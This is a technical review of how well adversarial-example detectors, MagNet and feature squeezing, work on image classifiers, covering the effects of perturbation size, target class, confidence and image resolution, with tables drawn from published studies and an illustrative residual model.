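Detection goes from rare to almost certain within a fourfold increase in perturbation size, and three standard attacks have average perturbation sizes in that range. Small differences in size between attacks can therefore produce very different detection rates. A real attack's perturbations also vary in size from image to image, which would make the change in detection rate more gradual than the table suggests.

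The results are very sensitive to the assumptions. For the 0.288 perturbation, a clean residual of 3 levels instead of 2 cuts the share flagged from 45% to 9%. A spread of 40% instead of 20% cuts it to 11%, and a spread of 10% raises it to 98%. If T copies half of the perturbation, only the other half reaches the residual, and the share flagged is 4%, the same as for a perturbation half the size. With a false positive limit of 0.5%, which MagNet uses for its CIFAR-10 pixel detector, the share flagged is about 35%, though that detector uses the L1 norm, so the model doesn't describe it exactly. The percentages also depend on the number of pixels, so they don't apply to larger images.

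The model also leaves out the middle term of the squared error. This is harmless for a δ in a random direction, since the term's standard deviation is only about 0.0045. But a correlation of only −0.1 between the perturbation and the clean residual would lower the share flagged to 21%, and +0.1 would raise it to 70%. An attacker who knew T could aim for a negative correlation.

### MagNet's own results

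Meng and Chen acknowledge that the reconstruction-error detector weakens when errors are small, but their results do not show how often it fails. Their percentages include images that the reformer corrected, so they are not detection rates. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for FGSM and the iterative attack, BIM, each at two perturbation sizes.

| Attack | ε | Accuracy without MagNet | Accuracy with MagNet |
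|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, L2 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |

In each pair, the larger perturbation does more damage to the undefended classifier but less to the defended one. The derivation predicts this if the detectors provide most of the defense against large perturbations. The figures also imply that the detectors flagged at most 76.3% of the images at an L2 limit of 0.25. The true share may be much lower, since 18.4% of the images never fooled the classifier and the reformer corrected an unknown number of the rest.

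Perturbation size does not fully explain the results, however. MagNet scored 93.7% against the L2 version of CW, even though that attack minimizes the size of the perturbation. The likely reason is that low-confidence CW stops as soon as the image crosses the class boundary, so a slight correction can bring it back, whereas the iterative attack keeps pushing the image further into the wrong class until it runs out of steps.

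Meng and Chen raised the confidence setting κ of the CW attack from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. At low confidence the reformer corrected most of the images, and at high confidence the detectors rejected them. Accuracy dipped in between, where the perturbation was too strong for the reformer to correct but too weak for the detectors to catch. They call this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker, though they measured accuracy above 80% throughout. The dip remained even when the low- and high-temperature detectors ran together.

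A later rerun found a much deeper dip. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* gives these accuracies for MagNet on CIFAR-10, counted in the same way:

| CW confidence κ | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with MagNet | 80.1% | 50.3% | 48.0% | 62.9% | 72.3% | 81.4% | 89.6% | 97.3% |

On MNIST the dip was shallow, from 98.7% at κ = 0 to 90.0% at κ = 15 and back up to 98.5% at κ = 40.

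Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that they could not reproduce MagNet's published results, even with its published training settings, and trained their own version. The two papers share three authors, so they do not confirm each other independently. The autoencoder may explain part of the gap. When Lu and colleagues increased the filters per layer from 3 to 256, MagNet did better against CW on CIFAR-10 at every confidence level. Both teams agree that the dip exists but not on how deep it is.

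### Do the reformer and the second detector cover small perturbations?

Meng and Chen argue that the reformer and the probability-divergence detector make up for this weakness by handling small perturbations. Whether this works depends on why the pixel detector missed the image.

Suppose the autoencoder removes the perturbation, but residuals on clean images vary too much for the pixel detector to flag the difference. The reconstruction is then close to the clean image, and the classifier will usually label it correctly. The classifier's output for the reconstruction will also differ sharply from its output for the altered image, so the divergence detector has a strong signal even though the pixel detector does not.

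If the autoencoder copies the perturbation, the classifier also mislabels the reconstruction, and its outputs for the image and the reconstruction barely differ. The pixel detector, the divergence detector and the reformer then all fail on the same image, because all three depend on the same kind of autoencoder.

Meng and Chen tested eight reformers without any detectors. They built CW examples at κ = 0 against the classifier combined with one autoencoder, then reformed them with a different autoencoder. The classifier labelled between 90% and 94% of the results correctly, which suggests that reconstruction alone can undo most small perturbations. Accuracy was almost zero when the attacker had targeted the defender's own autoencoder.

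Adding divergence detectors also helps. The standard MNIST version of MagNet has none, and Lu and colleagues added two, at temperatures of 10 and 40. Accuracy against CW then stayed above 96% at every confidence level, where the standard version had dropped to about 90%, but accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.13% to 97.75%.

On CIFAR-10, though, MagNet already had the reformer and both divergence detectors when the rerun measured 48.0% at κ = 20. The reply therefore holds reasonably well for perturbations that barely cross the class boundary, but not for somewhat larger ones that the reformer cannot undo and the detectors still miss. Lu and colleagues also found that strengthening MagNet's detectors did not remove its weakness against perturbations with a small L1 norm.

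Even when the reformer succeeds, it raises no alarm, so the operator does not learn of the attack from it. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only detections when they evaluate this defence. They observe that small perturbations on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet produce reconstruction errors similar to those of clean images. They accept that the reformer can still restore the correct label, and suggest building better denoisers for small perturbations.

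## Which perturbations does feature squeezing miss, small ones or large ones?

Feature squeezing mostly misses perturbations that survive the squeezing, and more of them survive when an attacker makes a given attack stronger. A pixel-difference detector has roughly the opposite weakness, because it can't easily distinguish small perturbations from the residuals of clean images. But feature squeezing can also miss small perturbations if they push the image only just across the class boundary. Across different attacks, perturbation size is a poor guide to the detection rate.

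### Detection rates by attack

The most detailed figures come from the 2018 test by Xu and colleagues. In each image set, they attacked the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The attacker knew the classifier but did not know about the detector. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that the joint detector flagged, using the squeezers and thresholds given above for each image set.

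| Attack | Class the attacker wants | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Any wrong class | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | Any wrong class | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | Any wrong class | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| JSMA | A chosen class | 83.7–88.5% | Not tested |
| CW-L0 | A chosen class | 98.1–100% | 98.2–100% |
| CW-L∞ | A chosen class | 98.1–100% | 97.9–100% |
| CW-L2 | A chosen class | 100% | 91.5–100% |

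CW-L0, CW-L2 and CW-L∞ are the three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map approach) is an older attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. On MNIST, the detector flagged at least 97.9% of the examples from every attack except CW-L0, where it flagged 91.1–93.8%. The ranges cover two choices of target, the next class in the list and the class the classifier considers least likely.

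Xu and colleagues measured detection on only half of the images, so these percentages come from small samples. The 20.8% for FGSM on CIFAR-10 matches 10 images detected out of 48, and the 55.0% for BIM matches 22 out of 40. With so few images, the true rates could plausibly range from 12% to 34% for FGSM and from 40% to 69% for BIM. Even the upper ends of those ranges are well below the rates for CW, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

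### Does size explain the misses?

Xu and colleagues were surprised that their detector did worst against FGSM and BIM, two of the earliest attacks. They suspected that these attacks escape detection because they make larger perturbations than the more advanced attacks, while the squeezers are suited to small ones. They did not test this explanation and left the question for future research.

In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue that the CW attacks are easy to counter partly because they change the image as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, untargeted CW-L2 reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and 2×2 median smoothing brought it back to 68.2%. The same smoothing gave 73.0% on clean images, so accuracy on the attacked images was only 4.8 points lower.

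FGSM fits the explanation. Its average L2 norm on CIFAR-10 was 0.863, three times that of CW-L2. BIM does not fit:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average L∞ | Average L2 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
| CW-L∞, next class | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98.1% |
| CW-L∞, least likely class | 0.014 | 0.527 | 100% |
| CW-L0, next class | 0.650 | 2.103 | 98.1% |

BIM made the smallest perturbations of the four attacks in both norms, yet the detector missed almost half of its examples. On ImageNet, BIM's largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged no more than about one brightness level, and the detector still missed over a third of its examples.

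The attacks also differ in their target class, and on both colour image sets the three with the lowest detection rates are the three that accept any wrong class. Such an attack can succeed by moving an image into a class that already resembles the right one, and squeezing may be less likely to reverse that error.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) provides some support for this. Sharma and Chen attacked the same classifiers with the same detection thresholds. With CW-L2 at κ = 10, the confidence setting Xu and colleagues had used, 32% of the untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the detector, and none of the targeted ones did. The untargeted perturbations were also smaller, with an average L2 norm of 0.274, against 0.368 and 0.445 for the two targets. If size alone decided the outcome, the untargeted attacks should have been easier to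 catch.

In the 2017 note, however, median smoothing restored the correct label about equally often for untargeted and targeted CW-L2 examples (68.2% and 67.2%), which is evidence against an effect of the target class. That experiment used a weaker classifier and CW's default settings, so it doesn't rule out such an effect in the later tests.

### Three ways a score can turn out

A prediction-change detector flags an example only if squeezing changes the classifier's output by more than a threshold. The invented cases below have two classes, with the wrong class listed first, and use the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14.

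| Type of example | Output before squeezing | Output after squeezing | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but fragile | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.05, 0.95) | 1.86 | Caught |
| Just over the boundary | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.05, 0.95) | 1.00 | Missed |
| Survives squeezing | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.18 | Missed |

The detector was designed for cases like the fragile example, where the classifier gives the wrong class a probability near 1 and squeezing reverses the prediction. Squeezing works equally well on the example just over the boundary, raising the correct class to 95% probability. The detector still misses this example because the classifier had lower confidence in the wrong class before squeezing, so its output changed less.

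With two classes, the score is twice the fall in the probability of the wrong class. To exceed 1.14, that probability has to fall by more than 0.57, so the detector can't catch any example that starts with less than 57% on the wrong class, however well the squeezer works. With more classes, the limit depends on r, the probability that the correct class still has before squeezing. If squeezing moves all the probability to the correct class, the score is

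2(1 − r),

which exceeds 1.14 only if r is below 0.43. An unconfident example can therefore still be caught if the remaining probability is spread over several other classes. This may be why the detector flagged most JSMA examples on CIFAR-10, even though the classifier gave them an average confidence of only about 40%.

DeepFool is the attack most likely to produce examples just over the boundary, because it stops almost as soon as the label changes. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's average confidence was 73% on DeepFool examples and 98% on CW-L2 examples. After 2×2 median smoothing, the classifier labelled 83% of the DeepFool images correctly, but a detector using only that squeezer flagged 71.7% of the successful ones. For CW-L2 aimed at the next class, the figures were 87% and 97.9%. The comparison is rough because the two percentages in each pair come from slightly different sets of images,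 but it suggests that squeezing restored the correct label for some DeepFool examples without changing the output enough for the detector to flag them.

Most FGSM and BIM images that escape detection do so because the classifier still mislabels them after squeezing. Out of 100 FGSM images on CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 15 correctly without squeezing and 38 after median smoothing. Smoothing therefore corrected a net 23 of the 85 successful attacks, or 27%. For BIM, it corrected 48 of 92, or 52%, which is close to the detection rate of 55%.

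Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to produce high-confidence examples where they could, because classifiers are usually very confident about clean images (92% on average for CIFAR-10) and a defender could easily reject an unconfident adversarial image. The near-perfect detection rates against CW therefore apply to examples the classifier is nearly certain about, so its prediction can change a lot when the image is squeezed. CW examples at κ = 0, which only just cross the decision boundary, could get lower scores from the detector.

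Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, use the same effect in an attack. One of their tests adds random noise to an image and measures the change in the classifier's output, much as feature squeezing does with its squeezers. To attack this test, they aimed to swap the probabilities of the correct and the wrong class and leave the others alone, rather than push the wrong class towards 100%, because the output changes more for an overconfident example, which makes it easier to detect.

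### Which squeezer catches what

The joint score hides large differences between the squeezers. The table shows the detection rate of each squeezer on CIFAR-10 when it works alone with its own threshold. The CW attacks target the next class.

| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW-L∞ | CW-L2 | CW-L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit depth | 0% | 5.0% | 50.9% | 37.7% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| 4-bit depth | 12.5% | 15.0% | 64.2% | 81.1% | 93.6% | 19.2% |
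| Non-local means 13-3-2 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 71.7% | 84.9% | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| 2×2 median | 18.8% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Joint (5-bit, median, non-local means) | 20.8% | 55.0% | 77.4% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.1% |

Median smoothing alone catches almost all the adversarial examples that the three squeezers catch together. Adding the other two squeezers catches one more FGSM example, three more DeepFool examples and no more BIM examples.

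According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), reducing colour depth is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing to remove large changes to a few. Smoothing does work well against CW-L0, which makes large changes to about 2% of the pixels. But on these images, reducing colour depth by 5-bit rounding caught none of the FGSM examples, even though FGSM makes small changes to nearly every pixel.

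### Why rounding doesn't remove small changes

With 5-bit rounding, one step is 255/31, or about 8.2 brightness levels. Suppose an attack raises every value in an image by 2 levels and the values are evenly spread. Then 2/8.2 of them, or about 24%, cross a rounding boundary and jump by a full step. The other 76% round to the same value as they would have without the attack. The average change after rounding is 0.24 × 8.2 = 2 levels, the same as before rounding.

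The same calculation works for any change smaller than a step:

| Change to every value, in levels | Share that cross a boundary | Average change after rounding | Root mean square change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 24% | 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 49% | 4 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 97% | 8 | 8.1 |

On average, rounding therefore preserves the perturbation but makes it more uneven, so its L1 norm stays about the same while its L2 norm grows. For a 2-level change, the L2 norm roughly doubles.

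The average matters because FGSM changes each value in the direction that raises the classifier's error, so the combined effect depends on the sum of the changes. In a simplified case, a classifier responds linearly and gives equal weight to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing each value by 2 levels in the harmful direction gives a total change of 6,144. After rounding, the expected total is still 6,144, and the randomness in which values cross a rounding boundary adds a standard deviation of only about 196, or 3%. Real classifiers are not linear, but the calculation shows how rounding can leave the combined effect of thousands of small, coordinated changes nearly intact.

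Rounding catches most CW-L2 examples even though it doesn't remove their perturbations, probably because it adds an error of its own that behaves much like random noise. This error has a root mean square of about 2.4 levels, compared with 1.3 for the average CW-L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues point out that when an attack moves an image only slightly across a class boundary, random noise can easily move it back. An image deep inside the wrong class is much harder to move back.

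Coarser rounding introduces more error and so changes the model's prediction on more adversarial examples. On ImageNet, 5-bit rounding alone caught 2.2% of the BIM examples, 4-bit rounding caught 8.9% and 3-bit rounding caught 55.6%. But coarser rounding also disturbs clean images more, so the detection threshold has to be higher.

An independent test of single transformations, in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, found the same weakness. It used ImageNet and a different classifier, Inception v3, and measured the change in output by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last column is the false positive rate.

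| Transformation | CW | FGSM | BIM | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit depth | 99% | 42% | 8% | 32% |
| Median smoothing | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Maximum smoothing | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |

With 5-bit rounding, the detector flagged clean images four times as often as BIM examples, because the BIM examples were more stable under rounding. Maximum smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the brightest value in a 3×3 window, caught most of the BIM examples, but it is harsher than median smoothing and flagged nearly twice as many clean images. This test used adversarial examples to set thresholds that balanced detection against false alarms, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues.

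### Why rounding works on handwritten digits

The assumption that pixel values are evenly spread does not hold for MNIST digits. Nearly all their pixels are too far from the 1-bit rounding cutoff for a change of 0.3 to carry them across it. Xu and colleagues' conference slides show one such pixel, which goes from 0.012 to 0.312 and rounds to 0 both times. They also show a grey pixel that goes from 0.571 to 0.271, so its rounded value flips from 1 to 0, but digits contain few grey pixels like this.

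On MNIST, 1-bit rounding alone caught all the FGSM examples and 97.9% of the BIM examples. Both attacks used perturbations of about 0.3 in L∞, roughly 20 to 40 times as large as the CIFAR-10 perturbations that 5-bit rounding failed to catch. Rounding removes a change to a pixel value unless the change carries the value across a rounding boundary, so it can remove even a large change if the boundaries are far enough away.

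Detection depends heavily on where the rounding boundaries lie. With 2 bits, the possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the lowest boundary is at 1/6. A black pixel raised by 0.3 now rounds to 0.33, so rounding makes the perturbation slightly larger instead of removing it. The detection rate for BIM drops from 97.9% to 6.4%, and the rate for FGSM drops to 61.5%.

Even the 1-bit squeezer misses some large perturbations. CW-L0 changes some pixels by almost the full brightness range, which takes them past the rounding cutoff, and 1-bit rounding detected only about 56% of its examples. Rounding also starts to fail against larger changes throughout the image. With PGD at ε = 0.4, the classifier's accuracy on 1-bit images fell to 87.6%.

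### What median smoothing leaves behind

Median smoothing has a similar limitation. It removes an isolated extreme pixel, but it can leave a change that affects every pixel in the window.

Suppose every pixel in a flat patch has the value v, and an attack such as FGSM shifts each one up or down by ε. Every value in the smoothing window is then either v + ε or v − ε, so the median is one of the two and the smoothed pixel is still off by ε. Smoothing leaves the perturbation unchanged where neighbouring pixels moved in the same direction, and where the directions were mixed, it scrambles the pattern but doesn't make the shifts any smaller. Scrambling can restore the correct label, because the pattern misleads the classifier, but it is less reliable than removing the perturbation. Photographs are rarely this flat, so the example shows only a tendency.

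### Larger perturbations from the same attack

Sharma and Chen found that more adversarial examples got past the joint detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as they increased an attack's strength and, with it, the size of the perturbation. Keeping the attack fixed makes this a cleaner test of size than comparing different attacks, which also differ in target class and confidence.

Yu and colleagues found the same on ImageNet with a ResNet-101 classifier, an attacker unaware of the detector and a false positive rate of 5%. They ran two attacks, each at two limits on the L∞ norm:

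| Attack | Detected at L∞ ≤ 0.03 | Detected at L∞ ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66.9% | 57.2% |
| "CW" | 30.4% | 1.4% |

The 1.4% and the near-perfect rates for CW in the 2018 test come from different attacks. The attack here uses CW's penalty function within a fixed perturbation budget and doesn't look for the smallest perturbation. The penalty favors a wide margin between the wrong class and the others, so the attack pushes the image deep into the wrong class, where squeezing has little effect on the output. The original CW attack stops at a set margin and keeps the perturbation as small as it can, so squeezing can more easily move the image out of the wrong class.

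Feature squeezing can also miss small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, Li and Shoukry report that it detected every PGD example but only 5% of FGSM and 14% of CW examples. They give neither the squeezer settings nor the false positive rate, and their detection rate includes examples that didn't fool the classifier, so some of the missed images may have been harmless. The PGD result is also hard to reconcile with the 55% detection rate that Xu and colleagues measured for BIM, a very similar attack, at the same average L∞ perturbation size.

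## What changes when the image has more pixels?

A small perturbation is harder to detect in a larger image only if it doesn't grow with the image. If an attack changes every pixel by the same amount at every image size, a pixel-difference detector should do about as well on photographs as on thumbnails. If the attack needs the same total change at every size, each pixel in a larger image changes less and the detector gets worse. Published measurements fall between these two cases.

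### Perturbation size per pixel value

For the CW-L2 attack aimed at the next class, Xu and colleagues recorded average L2 norms of 2.866 on MNIST, 0.288 on CIFAR-10 and 0.666 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more than twice the CIFAR-10 figure, but an ImageNet picture spreads it over 49 times as many values. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of values N gives the root mean square (RMS) change per value, and multiplying by 255 converts this to brightness levels:

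RMS change = 255 · ‖δ‖₂ / √N.

For ImageNet, √150,528 is about 388, so the change is 255 × 0.666 / 388 = 0.44 levels. The same calculation for the other attacks gives:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L2, next class | 26 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| DeepFool | Not tested | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| CW-L∞, next class | 37 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| BIM | 43 | 1.7 | 0.92 |
| FGSM | 54 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CW-L0, next class | 41 | 9.7 | 4.5 |

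From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the total L2 norm of the perturbation rises by a factor of 2.3 to 3.8, depending on the attack. It would have to rise sevenfold to keep the change per value constant, so that change falls by 45% to 67%. For FGSM and BIM, the fall partly reflects the settings Xu and colleagues chose, since the average L∞ norm of both attacks was half as large on ImageNet. CW-L2 and DeepFool have no set limit on perturbation size, so their figures are better evidence about the classifiers.

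An RMS change of 0.44 levels is smaller than one level, the smallest possible change to a value in an 8-bit image. Xu and colleagues rounded their attacked images to 8 bits, so each value changed by at least one level or not at all. If a perturbation has the average norm, at most 19% of the image's values can have changed (0.44² ≈ 0.19), and a detector has to identify the attack from those changes.

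The much larger figures for MNIST have little to do with image size. They are larger because its classifier tolerates far larger changes to a digit than the other two tolerate in a colour picture. Perturbation size also matters when images have the same number of pixels. SVHN's colour photographs of house numbers are 32×32 pixels, like CIFAR-10's images, and Aldahdooh and colleagues found that MagNet's detector worked on SVHN because the perturbations there were large.

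### The residual model at ImageNet size

The illustrative model used earlier for CIFAR-10 extends directly to larger images. The assumptions stay the same, including a clean residual of 2 levels RMS and a limit of 1% false positives, but there are now 150,528 values:

1. The squared error of a clean image averages (2/255)² × 150,528 = 9.26.
2. Its standard deviation is 20% of that, or 1.85.
3. The threshold is 9.26 + 2.33 × 1.85 = 13.57.
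4. The CW-L2 perturbation adds 0.666² = 0.44, or 0.24 standard deviations.
5. The average altered image is then 2.09 standard deviations below the threshold, and the detector flags about 2% of the altered images.

The detector also flags 1% of clean images, so it can barely recognise this attack. The same model flagged 45% at CIFAR-10 size.

| Attack | Flagged at CIFAR-10 size | Flagged at ImageNet size |
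|---|---|---|
| CW-L2, next class | 45% | 2% |
| DeepFool | 19% | 2% |
| CW-L∞, next class | Nearly 100% | 8% |
| BIM | 90% | 10% |
| FGSM | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| Every value changed by 2 levels | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last row is the same at both sizes because changing every value by 2 levels adds as much squared error as the average clean image has, which is five standard deviations however many values the image has.

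### A rule for scaling

The model reduces to one formula. Let D be the L2 norm of the perturbation, d = D/√N its RMS change per value, s the RMS clean residual per value, and c the standard deviation of the clean squared error as a fraction of its mean. The attack raises the squared error by

D² / (c · N · s²) = d² / (c · s²)

standard deviations. On the left, N is in the denominator: if the total L2 norm stays fixed, an image with 49 times as many values cuts the rise to 1/49. On the right, N does not appear: if the change per value stays fixed, so does the rise.

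The CW-L2 attack falls between these cases. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, D² grows 5.3 times and N grows 49 times, so the rise drops to about a ninth of its size, from 2.19 standard deviations to 0.24.

A fixed total change is harder to detect in a larger image because the differences in total squared error between clean images grow with the number of pixels, N. If foliage has 20% more squared error per pixel than an average scene, the gap between their totals is 49 times as large at 224×224 as at 32×32. The detection threshold has to allow for that gap, which soon exceeds the error a small perturbation adds.

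### Do clean images really differ that much?

The rule holds only if c stays the same at every size, as it does when some pictures are harder to reproduce throughout than others. If the errors at different values were instead independent and normally distributed, high and low errors would largely average out within each picture, and c would be √(2/N), or 2.6% at CIFAR-10 size and 0.4% at ImageNet size. The detector would then catch nearly every CW-L2 example at both sizes, and a fixed change per value would become easier to detect as images grew.

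Real photographs vary widely in how hard their pixels are to predict. *Learning Better Lossless Compression Using Lossy Compression* (2020) reports a measure of this, the number of bits per value it took to store each of 500 randomly chosen photographs without loss. The figures covered a wide range even though each was an average over a whole photograph, so the differences between pictures had not cancelled out over a very large number of pixels.

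A known result in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, is the square root law: the longest message a sender can safely hide grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels, N. In the residual model, the number of one-level changes that leaves the detection rate unchanged also grows as √N if errors are independent.

In *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) tested the law on photographs cropped to several sizes. They chose each crop so that hiding data in it was about as easy as in the full photograph, then adjusted the message length until a neural-network detector was right 76–77% of the time at every size.

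| Image size | Bits per pixel predicted by the law | Bits per pixel for equal detection | Total message, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 0.4 (starting point) | 0.4 | 26,000 |
| 512×512 | 0.225 | 0.320 | 84,000 |
| 1024×1024 | 0.125 | 0.289 | 303,000 |

With 16 times as many pixels, the law, including its logarithmic factor, allows a message five times as long. The measured figure was nearly 12 times. This is closer to the 16 times that a constant c would give, so the photographs behaved more like the residual model than like independent noise. The result suggests that a fixed change per pixel becomes slightly easier to detect in larger images, whereas the residual model predicts no difference. The comparison is imperfect because hidden messages are not adversarial perturbations and a trained network can use clues that a residual norm does not capture.

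Planolles and colleagues also found that a detector trained at one image size makes different mistakes at another. One network trained on 512×512 images wrongly flagged 29% of clean images at 256×256 and 16% at 1024×1024, although its overall accuracy was about the same at both sizes. An operator who changes the image size should therefore measure the false positive rate again. Remeasuring is unavoidable for a detector that uses a norm of the residual, because the norm grows with the number of values in the residual.

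### How noisy are the pixels of a photograph?

The model assumes a clean residual of 2 levels per value at both image sizes. If the residual were smaller for large photographs, the attack would be easier to detect. The residual would have to be about 0.66 levels, a third of the assumed value, for the detector to flag 45% of the CW-L2 examples at ImageNet size, as it does at CIFAR-10 size. Several properties of photographs affect the residual, some raising it and others lowering it.

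Sensor noise enlarges the residual, because a good denoiser removes it along with any perturbation. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, measured it by photographing 50 scenes twice each, once at a low ISO setting (little amplification of the sensor's signal) and once at a higher one with a shorter exposure. They modelled the variance of the noise at brightness y as

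σ² = β₁y + β₂,

so bright areas are noisier than dark ones in the raw data. Across their noisy images, the noise averaged about 2.7 levels out of 255. After conversion to ordinary colour images, the reported error corresponds to about 8 levels.

Some of those photographs were taken at high ISO, so everyday pictures taken in good light are less noisy. But even at the lowest ISO of a full-frame Sony camera, Plötz and Roth's constants imply noise of about 0.8 levels at medium brightness in the raw data. That is nearly twice the RMS change of the CW-L2 attack on ImageNet.

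Clean residuals also depend on the camera. The *Natural Image Noise Dataset* (2019) paper notes that small smartphone sensors produce noticeable noise even at their lowest ISO setting, whereas a single picture from a larger camera at its lowest ISO is clean enough to serve as a noise-free reference. Clean residuals will therefore vary more in a collection of photographs from many cameras, which raises c as well as s.

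Fine texture has a similar effect within a single picture. *Restore from Restored* (2020) explains that denoisers that average similar patches do better where a pattern repeats. Unusual detail therefore leaves larger errors than brickwork or sky. In *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021) observe that adversarial perturbations visibly disrupt smooth regions but only add clutter to already complex ones. When the residual is summed over the whole image, errors in the textured regions can hide a clear signal in the smooth ones.

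Compression could increase or decrease the residual. JPEG compression discards fine detail in small blocks, which can leave errors at the block edges but also removes some of the noise that a denoiser would otherwise remove. Researchers often treat earlier compression as contamination. For example, *Lossless Image Compression through Super-Resolution* (2020) describes shrinking photographs to 768 pixels on the longer side to reduce its traces.

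Mentzer, Agustsson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Full Resolution Learned Lossless Image Compression*, found such traces in their own data. They had shrunk their photographs to three-quarters size and saved them as JPEGs at a high quality setting (95). Their network learned the resulting patterns, and standard formats also stored the images in fewer bits. The preparation made the pixels more predictable, which suggests smaller residuals, although the shrinking may have contributed as well as the JPEG compression. A threshold set on images with one compression history may therefore give a different false positive rate on images with another.

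### What happens when a photograph is shrunk

Because researchers resize photographs to suit the classifier, the number of values in the model depends on the classifier and not on the camera.

Shrinking an image averages out some of its noise. According to *Image Denoising via Multi-scale Nonlinear Diffusion Models* (2016), replacing each block of four pixels with its average halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph from about 3,000 pixels high to 224 averages blocks about 13 pixels wide, which would cut independent noise of 8 levels to about 0.6. The real reduction is smaller because the noise in finished colour images is correlated between neighbouring pixels and between colours, as Plötz and Roth report. Rounding the result to 8 bits also adds an error of about 0.3 levels.

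Shrinking also makes neighbouring pixels less alike, since each step from one pixel to the next now covers more of the scene. A heavily shrunk picture has little sensor noise but a lot of abrupt detail, and a larger version has more noise but smoother transitions. Compression results show how strong the second effect is. Mentzer and colleagues list the bits per value that FLIF, the best of the conventional lossless formats they tested, needs for several image sets:

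| Images | Bits per value |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 | 5.08 |
| ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 | 4.54 |
| 512×512 crops from DIV2K, a set of high-quality photographs | 3.29 |
| Open Images photographs, at least 512 pixels on the longer side | 2.87 |
| RAISE-1k, a set of 1,000 camera photographs | 2.08 |

Only the top two rows compare versions of the same pictures. The pictures in the other rows differ in content and quality as well as size, so those rows can't show how much of the fall is due to size.

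Doubling image width from 32 to 64 pixels lowers the number of bits needed per value by 0.54 with FLIF, 0.68 with the simpler PNG format, and 0.26 with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. One bit fewer per value corresponds to roughly half the prediction error. If every further doubling lowered the number of bits by as much, going from 32 to 224 pixels (2.8 doublings) would reduce prediction errors by a factor of 2.9 for FLIF, 3.8 for PNG and 1.7 for PixelCNN.

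Gao and colleagues also report total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Clean images averaged 342 on CIFAR-10 and 13,390 on ImageNet. Divided by the number of values in an image, the average is 0.111 on CIFAR-10 and 0.089 on ImageNet, only 20% lower.

The table shows the recalculated share of CW-L2 examples flagged at ImageNet size when each of these reductions is applied to the model's clean residual of 2 levels.

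| Basis for the reduction | Clean residual, in levels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 2.0 | 2% |
| Total variation | 1.6 | 3% |
| PixelCNN | 1.2 | 5% |
| FLIF | 0.7 | 36% |
| PNG | 0.5 | 85% |

The assumption of equal noise per pixel therefore probably exaggerates the effect of size, but the amount is very uncertain. With the PNG figure, the model flags only 45% at CIFAR-10 size, which would reverse the result. That figure is also the least reliable of the three compression figures, because PNG predicts pixels crudely and overhead takes up a larger share of small files. None of these measures is an autoencoder's residual, and an autoencoder has the advantage of receiving the pixel it is reproducing as input.

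The total variation figures also cover attacks with a fixed limit on the change per value, which Gao and colleagues set to ε = 8/255 on both image sets. FGSM raised total variation by 41% on CIFAR-10 but only 21% on ImageNet, PGD by 24% and 15%, and BIM by 10% and 8%. By this measure, the attacks were less conspicuous in the larger images, contrary to the simple rule. The perturbations may have been smoother on ImageNet, with neighbouring pixels more often changing in the same direction. The classifiers also differed, so image size may not be the cause.

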